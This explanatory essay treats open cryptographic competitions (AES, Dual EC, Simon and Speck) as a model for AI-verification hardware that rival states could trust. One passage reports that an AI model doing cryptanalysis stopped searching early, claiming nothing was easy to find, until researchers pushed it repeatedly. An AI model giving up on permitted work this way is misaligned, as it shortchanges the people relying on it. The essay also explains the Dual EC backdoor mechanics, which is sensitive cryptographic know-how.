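# Open international cryptographic competitions as a model for AI verification hardware that rival states could trust

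## What a verification device must prove, and to whom

In an open cryptographic competition, a standards body publishes a call for encryption algorithms and the criteria it will use to judge them. Anyone in the world may submit a design or, over several rounds, publish an attack on someone else's. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has chosen algorithms this way since 1997. China long developed its national algorithms separately, but it opened its own international call in February 2025.

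AI verification hardware consists of devices, inside AI chips or attached to them, that produce evidence about what the chips are doing, so that another state can check compliance with an agreement. Two rivals would have to rely on the same device while each suspected the other of tampering with it. Cryptographers have spent decades on the related problem of getting people to trust a design when they distrust its designer.

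### What an agreement might limit

The agreement is still hypothetical, and so are its terms. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give some candidates. States might cap the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, or set a ceiling on its score in a test of dangerous abilities. They might require developers to measure how much a new model would help someone acquire weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing it widely. The rules would touch only very large projects, meaning thousands of AI chips running for multiple months. (Whether a given cap would make anyone safer is a separate question, which Baker and colleagues set aside.)

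A state that holds back alone may give its rival an advantage, and the rival can easily promise to hold back without doing so, so each side will want evidence. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, judges current techniques for reading a model's inner workings inadequate for proving anything reliable about the model to another party. Chips are easier to check. People can copy data and algorithms freely, but large-scale training needs physical machines in large data centres, where inspectors can count the machines and measure their power use. One company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

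Evidence from outside a data centre is limited. A satellite image shows the building but not what its chips are computing, and Baker and colleagues rank such images among the less robust supplements. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. These limits explain the interest in hardware inside the data centre, which could help establish that the chips did the work their owner declared, and that the declared work accounts for everything the chips could have done in the time. The hardware could not find a secret data centre, so states would still need their intelligence services for that.

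### Two opposite fears

The verifier is the state that inspects a data centre, and the host is the state whose data centre it inspects. Under a reciprocal agreement, the United States and China would each play both roles, so each would have to accept as host any safeguard it demanded as verifier.

The verifier worries about forged evidence. The host controls the building, power, network and guards, and may have the device to itself for months. Its engineers could open the casing and copy the secret that authenticates the device's reports. They could also feed a sensor a false signal, or replay last week's readings while the chips do something else. Baker and colleagues require methods to work even against a state determined to hide a violation. They expected that such a state could circumvent both on-chip features and attached devices until research makes substantial progress.

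The host worries about what else the device does. It would sit next to trained models, data and code that companies and governments guard closely, and a device with enough access to confirm a claim about a model may have enough access to help someone steal it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even a data centre's location or capacity could reveal other strategically sensitive information. The board also sees an advantage in computing hardware because states could tie verification to enforcement. The prospect of remote shutdown will alarm a host, since a switch that stops a violation also stops whatever else the chips were doing. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which helps only if the host believes the hardware contains that restriction and no way around it.

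The two fears lead to conflicting design requirements. A sealed device that nobody can open reassures the verifier, but the host does not want one beside its most valuable models. If the host can open and probe the device, the verifier has to worry that the host may have tampered with it. Letting either side build the device leaves the other with more to worry about. The board proposes multilateral auditing of the hardware and software, to build confidence that they contain no secret backdoors. The expert estimates it reports differ on whether hardware good enough for use between states is feasible at all, ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

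### The H20 dispute

China has already publicly raised the host's fear about a chip that nobody had offered as a verification device. The H20 is an AI chip that the American company Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export restrictions. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and relented in mid-July. On July 31, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the chip and submit supporting documents.

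Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) gives the Chinese regulator's statement in English. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It also said that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It offered no technical finding of its own. Ten days earlier, China's Ministry of State Security had warned the public that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips and use particular signals to control devices.

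Nvidia immediately denied that its chips had backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control, as Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*. In a longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company also argued that such features should not exist, because hackers could exploit any hidden control. It cited the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993 and which combined strong encryption with a built-in way for the government to obtain the keys. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and the existence of government access put users off.

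The denial did not settle much. By August 12, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) had reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging firms from using the H20, especially for government or national security work.

Fear may not explain all of this. China wants its own chip industry to grow, and American officials had irritated Chinese opinion by describing the H20 as well short of the best and its sale as a way to hold back Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that Beijing uses American controls to justify investment in domestic chip firms. The episode is therefore better evidence of the position of a vendor under suspicion than of what Chinese officials believed, for which it is weak evidence. Nvidia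 does not publish the full design of its chips, so outsiders could not check the accusation or the denial.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. According to CSIS, the draft does not mandate kill switches but orders a study of further features, including ones that throttle a chip's performance. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in a November 2026 interview that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports the interview and adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require cloud providers known as "neoclouds" outside the United States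 to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of chips. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre processors.

None of that shows that the H20 had a backdoor. But in 2025 Nvidia drew a line between hardwired controls and optional software controlled by the user, and the software is no longer optional for those cloud providers, so a Chinese official who distrusted the first denial has little reason to think that was a mistake.

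### Kerckhoffs's principle

Long before there were chips, armies faced a version of this problem, because they had to rely on equipment that the enemy would sooner or later get hold of. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, set out six requirements for a military cipher. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. By secrecy he meant keeping the tables, dictionaries and mechanical apparatus secret, not the key, which is the short piece of information that sender and receiver share. He argued that even if every clerk is honest, a secret apparatus that many people carry into the field may be lost in any engagement. The need for such secrecy, he wrote, more or less limited coded correspondence to commanders-in-chief. He also thought it essential that correspondents could change the key at will, but warned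 against counting on that in the middle of a long campaign.

Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, gives the modern wording of the principle, which is that security must lie only in the choice of keys, and designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge. The mathematician Claude Shannon put it as "the enemy knows the system".

A cipher can be reviewed openly without weakening it if its security depends only on the key. The owner can then publish the design and invite anyone to attack it. If the cipher is safe only while its design stays secret, showing the design to reviewers weakens it, so the owner has to choose between testing the cipher and protecting it.

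Kerckhoffs had seen that without such attacks, weak ciphers stay in use. During the Russo-Turkish war, a coded dispatch reached the French war ministry on a Sunday, when the man in charge of the ciphers was out. The minister didn't know the key, so he asked his son, an officer, to try without it, and had the text within hours. Kerckhoffs blamed the misplaced confidence in such ciphers partly on a complete lack of serious work on breaking them. He also felt obliged to defend printing their weaknesses, arguing that exposing a problem foreign enemies could exploit did not make him a bad citizen.

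His principle applies only partly to a verification device. In his setting, the users are all on one side and the enemy is outside. But the host and the verifier both use the device, and each is the other's enemy. If the device authenticates its reports with a secret key, the one thing that must stay secret is kept in the building of the host, who has the most reason to extract it.

### The basic vocabulary

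Some of the algorithms that come up in these contests are *block ciphers*, which use one secret key to scramble and unscramble fixed-size blocks of data. The American standard AES and the Chinese standard SM4 both work on 128-bit blocks, each long enough to hold 16 ordinary letters.

A *digital signature* shows who produced a message and that nobody has altered it. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If a power meter in a data centre signs the reading "700 watts at 14:00" and someone changes the 7 to a 3 before it reaches the verifier, the check fails.

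A *key-establishment scheme* lets two parties agree on a secret key over a line that others can tap. In a toy example, Alice and Bob publicly agree on the numbers 5 and 23. Alice secretly picks 6, divides 5⁶ by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, 8. Bob secretly picks 15, divides 5¹⁵ by 23 and sends Alice the remainder, 19. Alice then finds the remainder of 19⁶ when divided by 23, and Bob does the same with 8¹⁵. Both get 2, their shared secret. An eavesdropper who has seen 5, 23, 8 and 19 can find the 2 by trial because the numbers are so small. With suitably chosen numbers hundreds of digits long, no published method can find the secret in reasonable time on an ordinary computer, though a large quantum computer could.

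*Cryptanalysis* is the search for ways to defeat an algorithm faster than by trying every key. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another is weak, even though it has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, far too many to try by hand. The most common letter in an English text is usually *e*, and the next few are nearly as easy to guess, so a patient person can decode a page by hand in an afternoon.

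A *backdoor* is a hidden weakness that lets whoever planted it defeat a system that looks sound to others. For example, the power meter might work properly until the chips run three short bursts of activity and a pause, and from then on report that they are idle. The meter would pass every test that didn't include that pattern. A host who built the meter could use this to cheat. A verifier who built it could hide something else, such as a transmitter or an off switch. Both fears described above are largely fears of a backdoor, and they differ in who planted it.

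### What can be open

People who call a security technology "open" may mean different things. The *process* is open if outsiders can submit designs, see the criteria and publish attacks before the organizers choose a design. The *design* is open if anyone can read its complete description. The *manufactured object* is open if the people who must rely on a particular chip or box can establish that it matches that description. A technology can easily be open in one sense but not another. For example, a government can choose an algorithm in secret and then publish it in full, or the winner of a public contest can be made in a factory that admits no outsiders.

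A state that accepts a published cipher but distrusts foreign equipment can write its own version from the description. It can also test whether that version is correct, because the same key and the same block must always give the same output. This approach does not work for a verification device, because the verifier will not trust a copy built by the host, and the host will not trust one built by the verifier. Both have to accept the same physical device, installed in a particular room.

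All three sorts of openness appear in Baker and colleagues' list of unsolved problems. They suggest a NIST contest as one way to have outsiders attack the proposals. They call for highly vetted, open-source designs for a chip's security features. They also ask for a method of checking whether a scan of a finished chip matches the code describing its design.

An open international competition of the kind NIST runs would deal directly with the process and the design behind hardware for checking AI agreements, but the United States, China and other states might still not all accept the result. States have refused other states' cipher designs even when those designs were published. Ciphers offer the least guidance on the manufactured device. The nearest precedent for that is the equipment that nuclear inspectors and their hosts tried to build so that both could trust it.

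## The AES competition, 1997 to 2001

In January 1997 NIST announced that it would replace the main American encryption standard and that anyone could propose the replacement. It had good reason to try an open process, because the closed process used for the old standard had caused two decades of suspicion.

### DES and its unexplained tables

The old standard was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a block cipher that the US government adopted in 1977. The government had one candidate, from IBM. Berson (2020) recounts in *The AES Project* that the National Security Agency (NSA) worked with IBM to shorten the key and modify the *S-boxes*, which are lookup tables that replace one short string of bits with another. Everything else in DES shuffles bits or adds them together, which an attacker could undo with simple algebra, so the cipher's strength depends heavily on the numbers in the tables.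 The government did not explain how those numbers were chosen, and several of the few academic cryptographers in the 1970s suspected a trap door.

Critics also disliked DES's 56-bit key, which allows about 72 quadrillion possible keys. A government workshop in 1977 concluded that 48 bits would have been unacceptable, 56 was acceptable and 64 would have been better. Critics kept saying that 56 was too few, and they were right. In 1997 thousands of computers working together found a DES key in 96 days by trying possible keys. A year later a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000 did it in 56 hours.

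The critics were wrong about the S-boxes. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published *differential cryptanalysis*, in which the attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference spreads. DES resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the design at IBM, disclosed that the team had known about the attack since 1974 and had strengthened the S-boxes against it. After discussions with the NSA, they kept the design criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed the technique.

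So the secrecy had hidden both a decision that weakened the cipher and one that strengthened it. For seventeen years, outsiders could not establish that the tables were an improvement rather than a backdoor.

As a compromise, in 1993 the government let five outside experts examine SKIPJACK, the classified cipher inside the Clipper chip. They reported no significant risk of a shortcut attack. Smid, the NIST official responsible for the AES work, recalls in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2021) that this changed few minds. The experts seem to have been right, since cryptographers considered SKIPJACK strong for its key length when the government published it in 1998. But the government had picked the experts, and nobody else could repeat their work. Private inspections of verification hardware by a few vetted experts will face the same difficulty.

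### From draft rules to fifteen candidates

NIST began by publishing draft requirements for comment on January 2, 1997. Seventy-three people came to its Maryland campus on April 15 to debate them. They wanted 128-bit and 256-bit keys to be mandatory. Smid considers this a very significant result because the government had not set the key size by itself.

The formal call followed on September 12 and required a block cipher with 128-bit blocks and keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. (Berson's summary gives the block length as 256 bits, a size the workshop discussed but the call left optional.) Each team had to submit a full specification, working source code and its own analysis of known attacks. NIST wanted the winner to be royalty-free worldwide. Security would count most, followed by what NIST called "cost", which included speed and memory use, and by qualities such as flexibility and simplicity.

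NIST offered no prize money and had no budget for outside research. It could offer the winner the honour of designing the standard and everyone else good targets for publishable attacks. Smid's team was not at all sure that this would be enough to attract participants.

NIST received 21 packages, of which 15 were complete. The submitters came from twelve countries. Berson counts fifteen nationalities among the authors: Armenian, Australian, Belgian, Canadian, Costa Rican, French, German, Greek, Israeli, Japanese, Korean, Norwegian, Swiss, British and American. The list includes no Chinese or Russian authors. The competition is therefore good evidence about trust between states that were mostly on friendly terms, but much weaker evidence about trust between rivals.

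US export controls on encryption software made even this much cooperation awkward. At first, NIST could send the candidates' reference code abroad only to people who promised to keep it for personal use. People outside the United States then wrote their own versions from the published descriptions, which solved the problem.

### Three conferences and a choice

The candidates' designers first presented their work in Ventura, California, in August 1998. According to Berson, Richard Schroeppel, who had designed a rival candidate, broke Deutsche Telekom's cipher, MAGENTA, from the audience during its presentation.

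By the second conference, in Rome in March 1999, cryptographers had claimed attacks on five of the fifteen candidates: MAGENTA, LOKI97, FROG, DEAL and SAFER+. At the end of the conference, NIST asked attendees on a feedback sheet which candidates should go forward. It treated the answers as unofficial, but the five ciphers with the best scores were the finalists it announced that August. A third conference followed in New York in April 2000. A mailing-list post, *AES cryptosystem contenders... a look back*, gives the results of a later informal vote on the finalists.

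| Finalist | Submitted by | Rome, for and against | Vote on finalists, for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rijndael | Two Belgian cryptographers | 77–1 | 86–10 |
| Serpent | A British, Israeli and Norwegian team | 52–7 | 59–7 |
| Twofish | An American team | 64–3 | 31–21 |
| RC6 | RSA Laboratories (US) | 79–6 | 23–37 |
| MARS | IBM (US) | 58–6 | 13–84 |

On a panel in New York, a member of each finalist team had to name a favourite design other than their own. Vincent Rijmen, who co-designed Rijndael, chose RC6. The other four chose Rijndael, provided it was lengthened to at least 18 rounds (repetitions of its basic scrambling step).

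A team of NIST staff made the final decision. They considered a points system but rejected it because many of the criteria were subjective and the public had never agreed on how to weight them, so they made an overall judgement instead. They also decided against naming several winners, since manufacturers said they would have to implement all of them. Outsiders could check every published attack, but they had to accept NIST's opinion on how to trade speed against security.

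Some Europeans had predicted that NIST would favour IBM, its old partner on DES. On October 2, 2000, NIST instead chose Rijndael, which ran well on everything from large processors to smart cards. NIST's *AES Development* dates the final standard, FIPS 197, to November 26, 2001. After that the cipher was known as the Advanced Encryption Standard, or AES.

The NSA did not enter a cipher, though some of its staff badly wanted to. The agency was also advising NIST on the evaluation, and its leaders decided against competing. Smid writes that if the NSA had won, people might have concluded that NIST had rigged the contest, and if it had lost, its staff might have been angry and embarrassed. The agency helped NIST in other ways, including by simulating how the five finalists would perform in chips (Weeks, Bean and colleagues, *Hardware Performance Simulations of Round 2 Advanced Encryption Standard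 Algorithms*).

NIST worried that the NSA might report a classified weakness in a candidate, which NIST would then have to drop without saying why. The two agencies discussed this but found no good solution. They hoped it would not happen, and it didn't. A foreign government would have worried instead that the NSA might find a weakness and keep it secret, and the competition had no rule that could have prevented that.

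### Security margin

The panel's remark about 18 rounds was a request for more security margin. In each round of AES, an S-box replaces every byte of the 16-byte block. The cipher then moves the bytes around, mixes them in groups of four and adds in material derived from the key. The last round leaves out the mixing. AES uses ten rounds with a 128-bit key, twelve with a 192-bit key and fourteen with a 256-bit key. A single round would be very weak, but each further round makes the cipher harder to attack. Cryptanalysts therefore test versions with fewer rounds. The security margin is the gap in rounds between the longest version they can break and the full design.

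*Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker et al., 2000) explains NIST's choice of Rijndael and lists the attacks known at the time. Cryptanalysts had attacked six or seven of Rijndael's ten rounds with 128-bit keys, and at most nine of Serpent's 32 rounds. NIST chose Rijndael even though it rated the cipher's security margin "adequate" and those of Serpent, Twofish and MARS "high".

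NIST had reasons not to rely too heavily on the measure. In a short contest, a cipher that looks easy to analyse attracts more attacks and so appears weaker than one nobody has worked out how to approach. An unusual design may score well only because it is new. Rounds are also hard to compare. MARS had 16 rounds that used the key and 16 that did not, so it could be counted as either a 16-round or a 32-round cipher.

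NIST's choice has held up. More than a quarter of a century later, the published attacks that recover an AES-128 key substantially faster than trying every key still reach only seven of the cipher's ten rounds. In 2021 a Singapore team announced an attack on eight, but as NTU's *Finding the Keys to the Kingdom* explains, it applies when AES is used to compute a *hash*, a short fingerprint of some data, and it reverses the fingerprint rather than finding a key. Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger's *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES* describes a key-recovery attack on all ten rounds, but it takes 2¹²⁶·¹ operations, which is less than a fourfold saving over the 2¹²⁸ needed to try every key and still impossible in practice.

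This lack of progress is evidence that AES is secure, because so many people had a reason to attack it. Anyone who broke AES would become famous, and even a modest improvement on the seven-round attacks would merit a paper. Nobody gets a comparable reward for attacking an obscure proprietary cipher, so the absence of known attacks on one is only weak evidence of its security.

The public record on AES shows what published researchers can do, but an intelligence agency may be able to do more. In the case of DES, IBM and the NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis for some sixteen years before anyone published it. A state that distrusts AES can reduce this worry by having its own cryptanalysts study the design, but it cannot find out what another state's cryptanalysts have discovered.

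### The seven-round attack of 2026

Research on seven-round AES shows how slowly a margin like this shrinks. The work an attack takes is given in powers of two, so adding one to the exponent doubles it. *Chosen plaintexts* are blocks that the attacker selects and gets the victim to encrypt. An attack known by 2000 needed nearly every possible block. Orr Dunkelman, Nathan Keller and Adi Shamir reduced the number of chosen plaintexts needed in 2010, and *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting* (Derbez, Fouque and Jean, 2012) reduced it again.

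Their combination of data and running time was the best of its kind until July 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model built by Anthropic, found a way to run the attack 200 to 800 times faster. *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, by Nasr and Carlini, describes the method.

| Attack on seven-round AES-128 | Chosen plaintext blocks | Work, in encryptions |
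|---|---|---|
| Known by 2000 | nearly 2¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁰ |
| Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir, 2010 | 2¹¹⁶ | 2¹¹⁶ |
| Derbez and colleagues, 2012 | 2¹⁰⁵ | 2⁹⁹ |
| Nasr and Carlini, 2026 | 2¹⁰⁵ | 2⁸⁹·³ to 2⁹¹·⁴ |

The attack treats the seven rounds as a core of four, with one round before it and two after. If 256 inputs to the core differ only in their first byte, the first bytes of the outputs form a list of 256 bytes. There are 2²⁰⁴⁸ conceivable lists, but four rounds of AES can produce only a tiny fraction of them, few enough that the attacker could in theory compute them all beforehand and store them in an enormous table. The attacker then collects real encryptions, guesses the few key bytes that matter in the outer rounds, works inward to the core and looks up the resulting list, which will be in the table if the guess is right and almost certainly won't be otherwise.

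In the 2012 version, one of those key bytes had to be guessed by brute force, with 256 lookups for every candidate. The model avoided this by using the structure of the AES S-box, which takes the reciprocal of a byte in a number system with only 256 elements and then applies a fixed, simple transformation. Because of this structure, the missing information distorts the whole list in a regular way. Where the table has a difference *d*, the attacker sees *s*²/*d* + *s*, with the same unknown *s* throughout. Subtracting one such value from another removes the added *s*, and dividing one of these differences by another removes the *s*², leaving a quantity that can be computed without knowing *s*. The model turned this into a fingerprint of the list, which it called a Möbius bridge, so that one lookup could replace 256. Computing the fingerprint in the obvious way would have taken as much computation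 as it saved, so the model needed several more shortcuts to achieve a net saving.

Nechvatal and colleagues had anticipated something like this in 2000, noting that the S-box's mathematical structure "might conceivably aid an attack" but was not hidden, as a trapdoor would be. The designers had used a formula partly because it gives provable resistance to differential cryptanalysis, and partly because it left them little room to plant anything. Anyone could explain the AES table from the start, whereas for years nobody outside the DES project could explain its tables. Attackers eventually got a little help from the AES table's known structure, but everyone who relies on the cipher could see that they had.

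The attack does not break full AES, for two reasons. It covers only seven rounds, three short of the full cipher, and each extra round adds key bytes to guess. Even against seven rounds, the faster method still needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen blocks encrypted under a single key. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) estimates that just streaming that much data at a terabyte per second would take about 20 trillion years. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), on Cryptography Engineering, the cryptographer Matthew Green considers the result a small increment and much less interesting than the attack on HAWK, a candidate in a later NIST contest, that Anthropic published the same day.

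Nobody can run an attack of this size, so Nasr and Carlini tested it in parts. They ran the full attack on a miniature AES with a 24-bit key. On full-size seven-round AES, they skipped the two steps that are too large to carry out and recovered all 50 planted keys. A computer-checked proof covers the central identity. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model took about a week and $100,000 to find the attack, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Green thinks checking is now the bottleneck for results like this. A future competition might receive far more attacks than AES did and have trouble working out which are real.

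In its first runs, the model stopped searching, writing that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied block cipher in existence. The researchers had to tell it repeatedly to keep going. Human cryptanalysts may well have often reasoned the same way.

A cipher's reputation for being well studied can discourage people from studying it, so the number of years AES has been open to scrutiny somewhat overstates how closely it has been studied.

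### The NSA's approval in 2003

In June 2003 the NSA announced that AES could protect classified US information. Any of the three key lengths was sufficient up to SECRET, but TOP SECRET required 192 or 256 bits. Before the government could buy a product that used AES to protect national security information, the NSA had to review and certify it.

The NSA was now prepared to protect American secrets with a cipher designed by two Belgians, which Berson rightly calls a powerful public endorsement. The decision should also have given other countries some reason to trust AES, because if the NSA had known of a weakness in it, the agency would have been gambling that no other country's codebreakers would ever find it.

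The NSA did not need to trust Rijndael's Belgian designers, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, to approve the cipher, because it could check their work itself. It had the complete design, had advised NIST during the competition, and, according to Cryptography Engineering, did substantial testing that it never published. Belgium was also a NATO ally, and NIST, an American agency, had made the selection.

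The approval covered only the algorithm, and the NSA kept a veto over each piece of equipment that contained it. If two states had to share one verification device, both would want that veto.

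## Published designs that other states distrusted: Dual EC, Speck and Kuznyechik

A state with good cryptanalysts can check a published design line by line, as the NSA did with AES, and still not know why the designer made those choices. Between 2004 and 2019, foreign experts had full descriptions of a random-number generator and two ciphers from the NSA, and of a cipher and a hash function from Russia. Many came to distrust all five.

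### Dual EC and the number e

Computers need random numbers to make secret keys. They can gather only a little real randomness, so they stretch it into a long stream with a *pseudorandom number generator*. The generator keeps a secret number, called its state, and at each step uses it to compute an output and a new state. Anyone who learns the state can compute every later output, including the keys. A browser and a secure website send each other some of these outputs unencrypted before they agree on a key, so the outputs must not reveal the state.

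Dual EC was one of four generators in SP 800-90, a standard that NIST published in June 2006. The NSA had supplied Dual EC, though NIST apparently did not say so in anything it published at the time.

A version of Dual EC with small numbers shows why it drew suspicion. It has two public constants, Q = 5 and P = 8, and keeps only remainders after division by 23. If the state is 7, the generator outputs the remainder of 5⁷, which is 17, and its new state is the remainder of 8⁷, which is 12. An outsider sees only the 17. But the designer could have chosen 8 because it is the remainder of 5⁶, and kept a note of the 6. The designer could then raise the output to the sixth power, because (5⁷)⁶ equals (5⁶)⁷ and so has the same remainder as 8⁷. The remainder of 17⁶ is 12, which gives the designer the new state without knowing the old one.

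Dual EC does this with points on an *elliptic curve*, which are pairs (x, y) satisfying y² = x³ + ax + b, again using remainders but with a 256-bit prime instead of 23. A rule for adding points makes it possible to add a point P to itself *s* times, which gives *s*P. This is quick to compute, but nobody has published a feasible way to get *s* back from *s*P on an ordinary computer. If x(A) means the x-coordinate of the point A, and sᵢ is the current state, the generator computes:

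- output: rᵢ = x(sᵢQ), without its top 16 bits
- next state: sᵢ₊₁ = x(sᵢP)

The standard fixes P and Q. On this curve there is always some number *e* for which P = *e*Q. Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, showed what someone who knows *e* can do with one 30-byte output:

1. The generator has dropped 16 bits of the x-coordinate, so try all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways of filling them in.
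2. For each candidate x, compute x³ + ax + b and look for a square root y. About half the candidates have none and drop out. Each of the others gives a point A, and for the right candidate A is sᵢQ. (There are two square roots, but they lead to the same result.)
3. Multiply A by *e*. For the right candidate this gives *e*sᵢQ = sᵢ(*e*Q) = sᵢP, whose x-coordinate is the next state.
4. Run the generator forward from each of the 32,000 or so surviving states, and keep the one that matches the next bytes of output.

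In Shumow and Ferguson's experiments, 32 bytes of output always identified the state. They had to substitute their own Q because they did not know *e* for the official one. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) describes the same substitution in commercial software for secure web connections. With 16 processors, the attack took about two seconds on one version of RSA Security's BSAFE library and at most 64 minutes on another.

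### Nine years of warnings

The designers could easily have shown that they did not know *e* by hashing a public phrase and using the result as the x-coordinate of Q. Finding *e* would then have been as infeasible for them as for everyone else. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. He added that the NSA had vetoed generating Q openly and that he was not allowed to discuss that idea in public.

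Ferguson reported the attack to an American standards committee in 2005. According to Kelsey, the NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for certification. NIST then added an appendix explaining how users could generate their own points, but it advised against doing so, and its rules denied certification to anyone who did.

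Shumow and Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, presented their finding at a conference in August 2007. They said they could not tell whether the designer knew *e*, and explicitly did not accuse NIST of planting a back door. NIST wrote to the security expert Bruce Schneier that it would not withdraw the algorithm because it had no evidence that anyone had, or ever would have, the secret numbers. The lack of evidence was a poor test, because anyone who had *e* would have good reason to hide it.

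By then Dual EC was also an international standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where each country's standards body has one vote, had been drafting a standard for random-number generators that did not include it. In 2003, 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved the draft. The United States objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC. ISO published a standard containing Dual EC in 2005.

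On September 5, 2013, the *New York Times*, ProPublica and the *Guardian* reported on classified documents that Edward Snowden had leaked. The *Times* wrote that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness in Dual EC. Public cryptographers had considered Dual EC dead since 2007, but dozens of commercial libraries still offered it, and RSA Security's BSAFE used it by default. *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) noted that RSA Security warned developers against that default two weeks after the September reports. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the company $10 million to make Dual EC the default. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014.

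Nobody has published *e*. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in 2014 that the agency had simply wanted the generator for its own use. The case against the NSA is therefore circumstantial, but an agency that did not want to know *e* had no obvious reason to veto a method that would have proved it did not know *e*.

The scandal also damaged trust in NIST, which had just spent a decade earning it through open contests. At the NIST director's request, an outside advisory committee convened a panel of experts to review how the agency developed its cryptographic standards. The committee reported in July 2014 that NIST could ask the NSA for advice but had to be able to assess it and reject it. After two rounds of public comment, NIST issued new rules in *Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2016), known as IR 7977. They cover how the agency picks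 algorithms for standardization and how it reviews and resolves public comments, which would have mattered in 2006. According to AFCEA's *NIST Releases Cryptographic Standards and Guideline Document*, they also name federal agencies and their suppliers as NIST's primary stakeholders, and a foreign government could reasonably take this to mean that those groups' interests come first.

### Simon and Speck

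The NSA published two block ciphers, Simon and Speck, in June 2013, the month newspapers began printing Snowden's documents. The ciphers suit devices with very little computing power, and the United States proposed them for an ISO standard in 2014. Russia supported the proposal at first, while Norway and Germany objected. Two of the NSA's designers became the project's editors, which put them in charge of handling other countries' comments.

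Dual EC had an unexplained constant. Simon and Speck lacked a *design rationale*, an account of which attacks the designers tried and why they chose, for example, 32 rounds rather than 40. ESMT's *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards* describes publishing one as practically mandatory for a new cipher, but an NSA designer told delegates in 2015 that doing so was not the designers' job.

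Under pressure, the NSA team released a document in 2017 that put the ciphers' security margins at around 30% on average and above 25% in every case. ISO experts recalculated the margins from the document's other figures and got at most 18.2% for any version of Speck and as little as 12.5% for some versions of Simon. The designers replied that the experts had taken a deliberately cautious estimate literally. They then cut that estimate from 50% to 25% without saying where either number came from.

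Delegates also asked whether the NSA had known in 2013 about all the attacks that academics later published, and whether it knew of any others. The editors refused to answer. Menn (2017) reported in *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight* that experts from Germany, Japan and Israel, all friendly to the US, feared the agency was promoting the ciphers because it could break them. Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate, told Reuters that he did not trust the designers. The NSA dropped all but the strongest versions of the ciphers.

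In early 2018 the countries voted 14 to 8 in favour, short of the two-thirds majority the experts were using as the threshold. The NSA puts the effective threshold at 75%. In April, delegates from 16 countries met in Wuhan, where eight voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue and four abstained.

NSA's *SIMON and SPECK Information Paper* argues in the agency's defence that more than 70 papers of outside analysis supported its view that the ciphers were secure, that it had certified one version for protecting US national security systems, and that a majority had voted in favour at every ballot. NSA also attested that it knew of no technique that would let anyone exploit either cipher. This nearly answered the delegates' second question, but they had already cancelled the project.

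The defence has some force, since the delegates themselves said that their decision was not a statement about the ciphers' security. A large body of cryptanalysis had failed to break either cipher, but the delegates still wanted to know what the designers knew. That was a reasonable request, because IBM and the NSA had kept an attack secret while they designed DES.

ISO still published two standards in November 2018 for using the ciphers in radio tags that identify goods and equipment, according to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. A different subcommittee, responsible for automatic identification, handles those standards, and the cryptographers' refusal in April did not bind it.

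### Kuznyechik's lookup table

A centre of Russia's Federal Security Service developed the block cipher Kuznyechik with the company InfoTeCS. Kuznyechik uses the same S-box as Streebog, an earlier Russian hash function. The designers published this S-box, called π, only as a table of 256 numbers.

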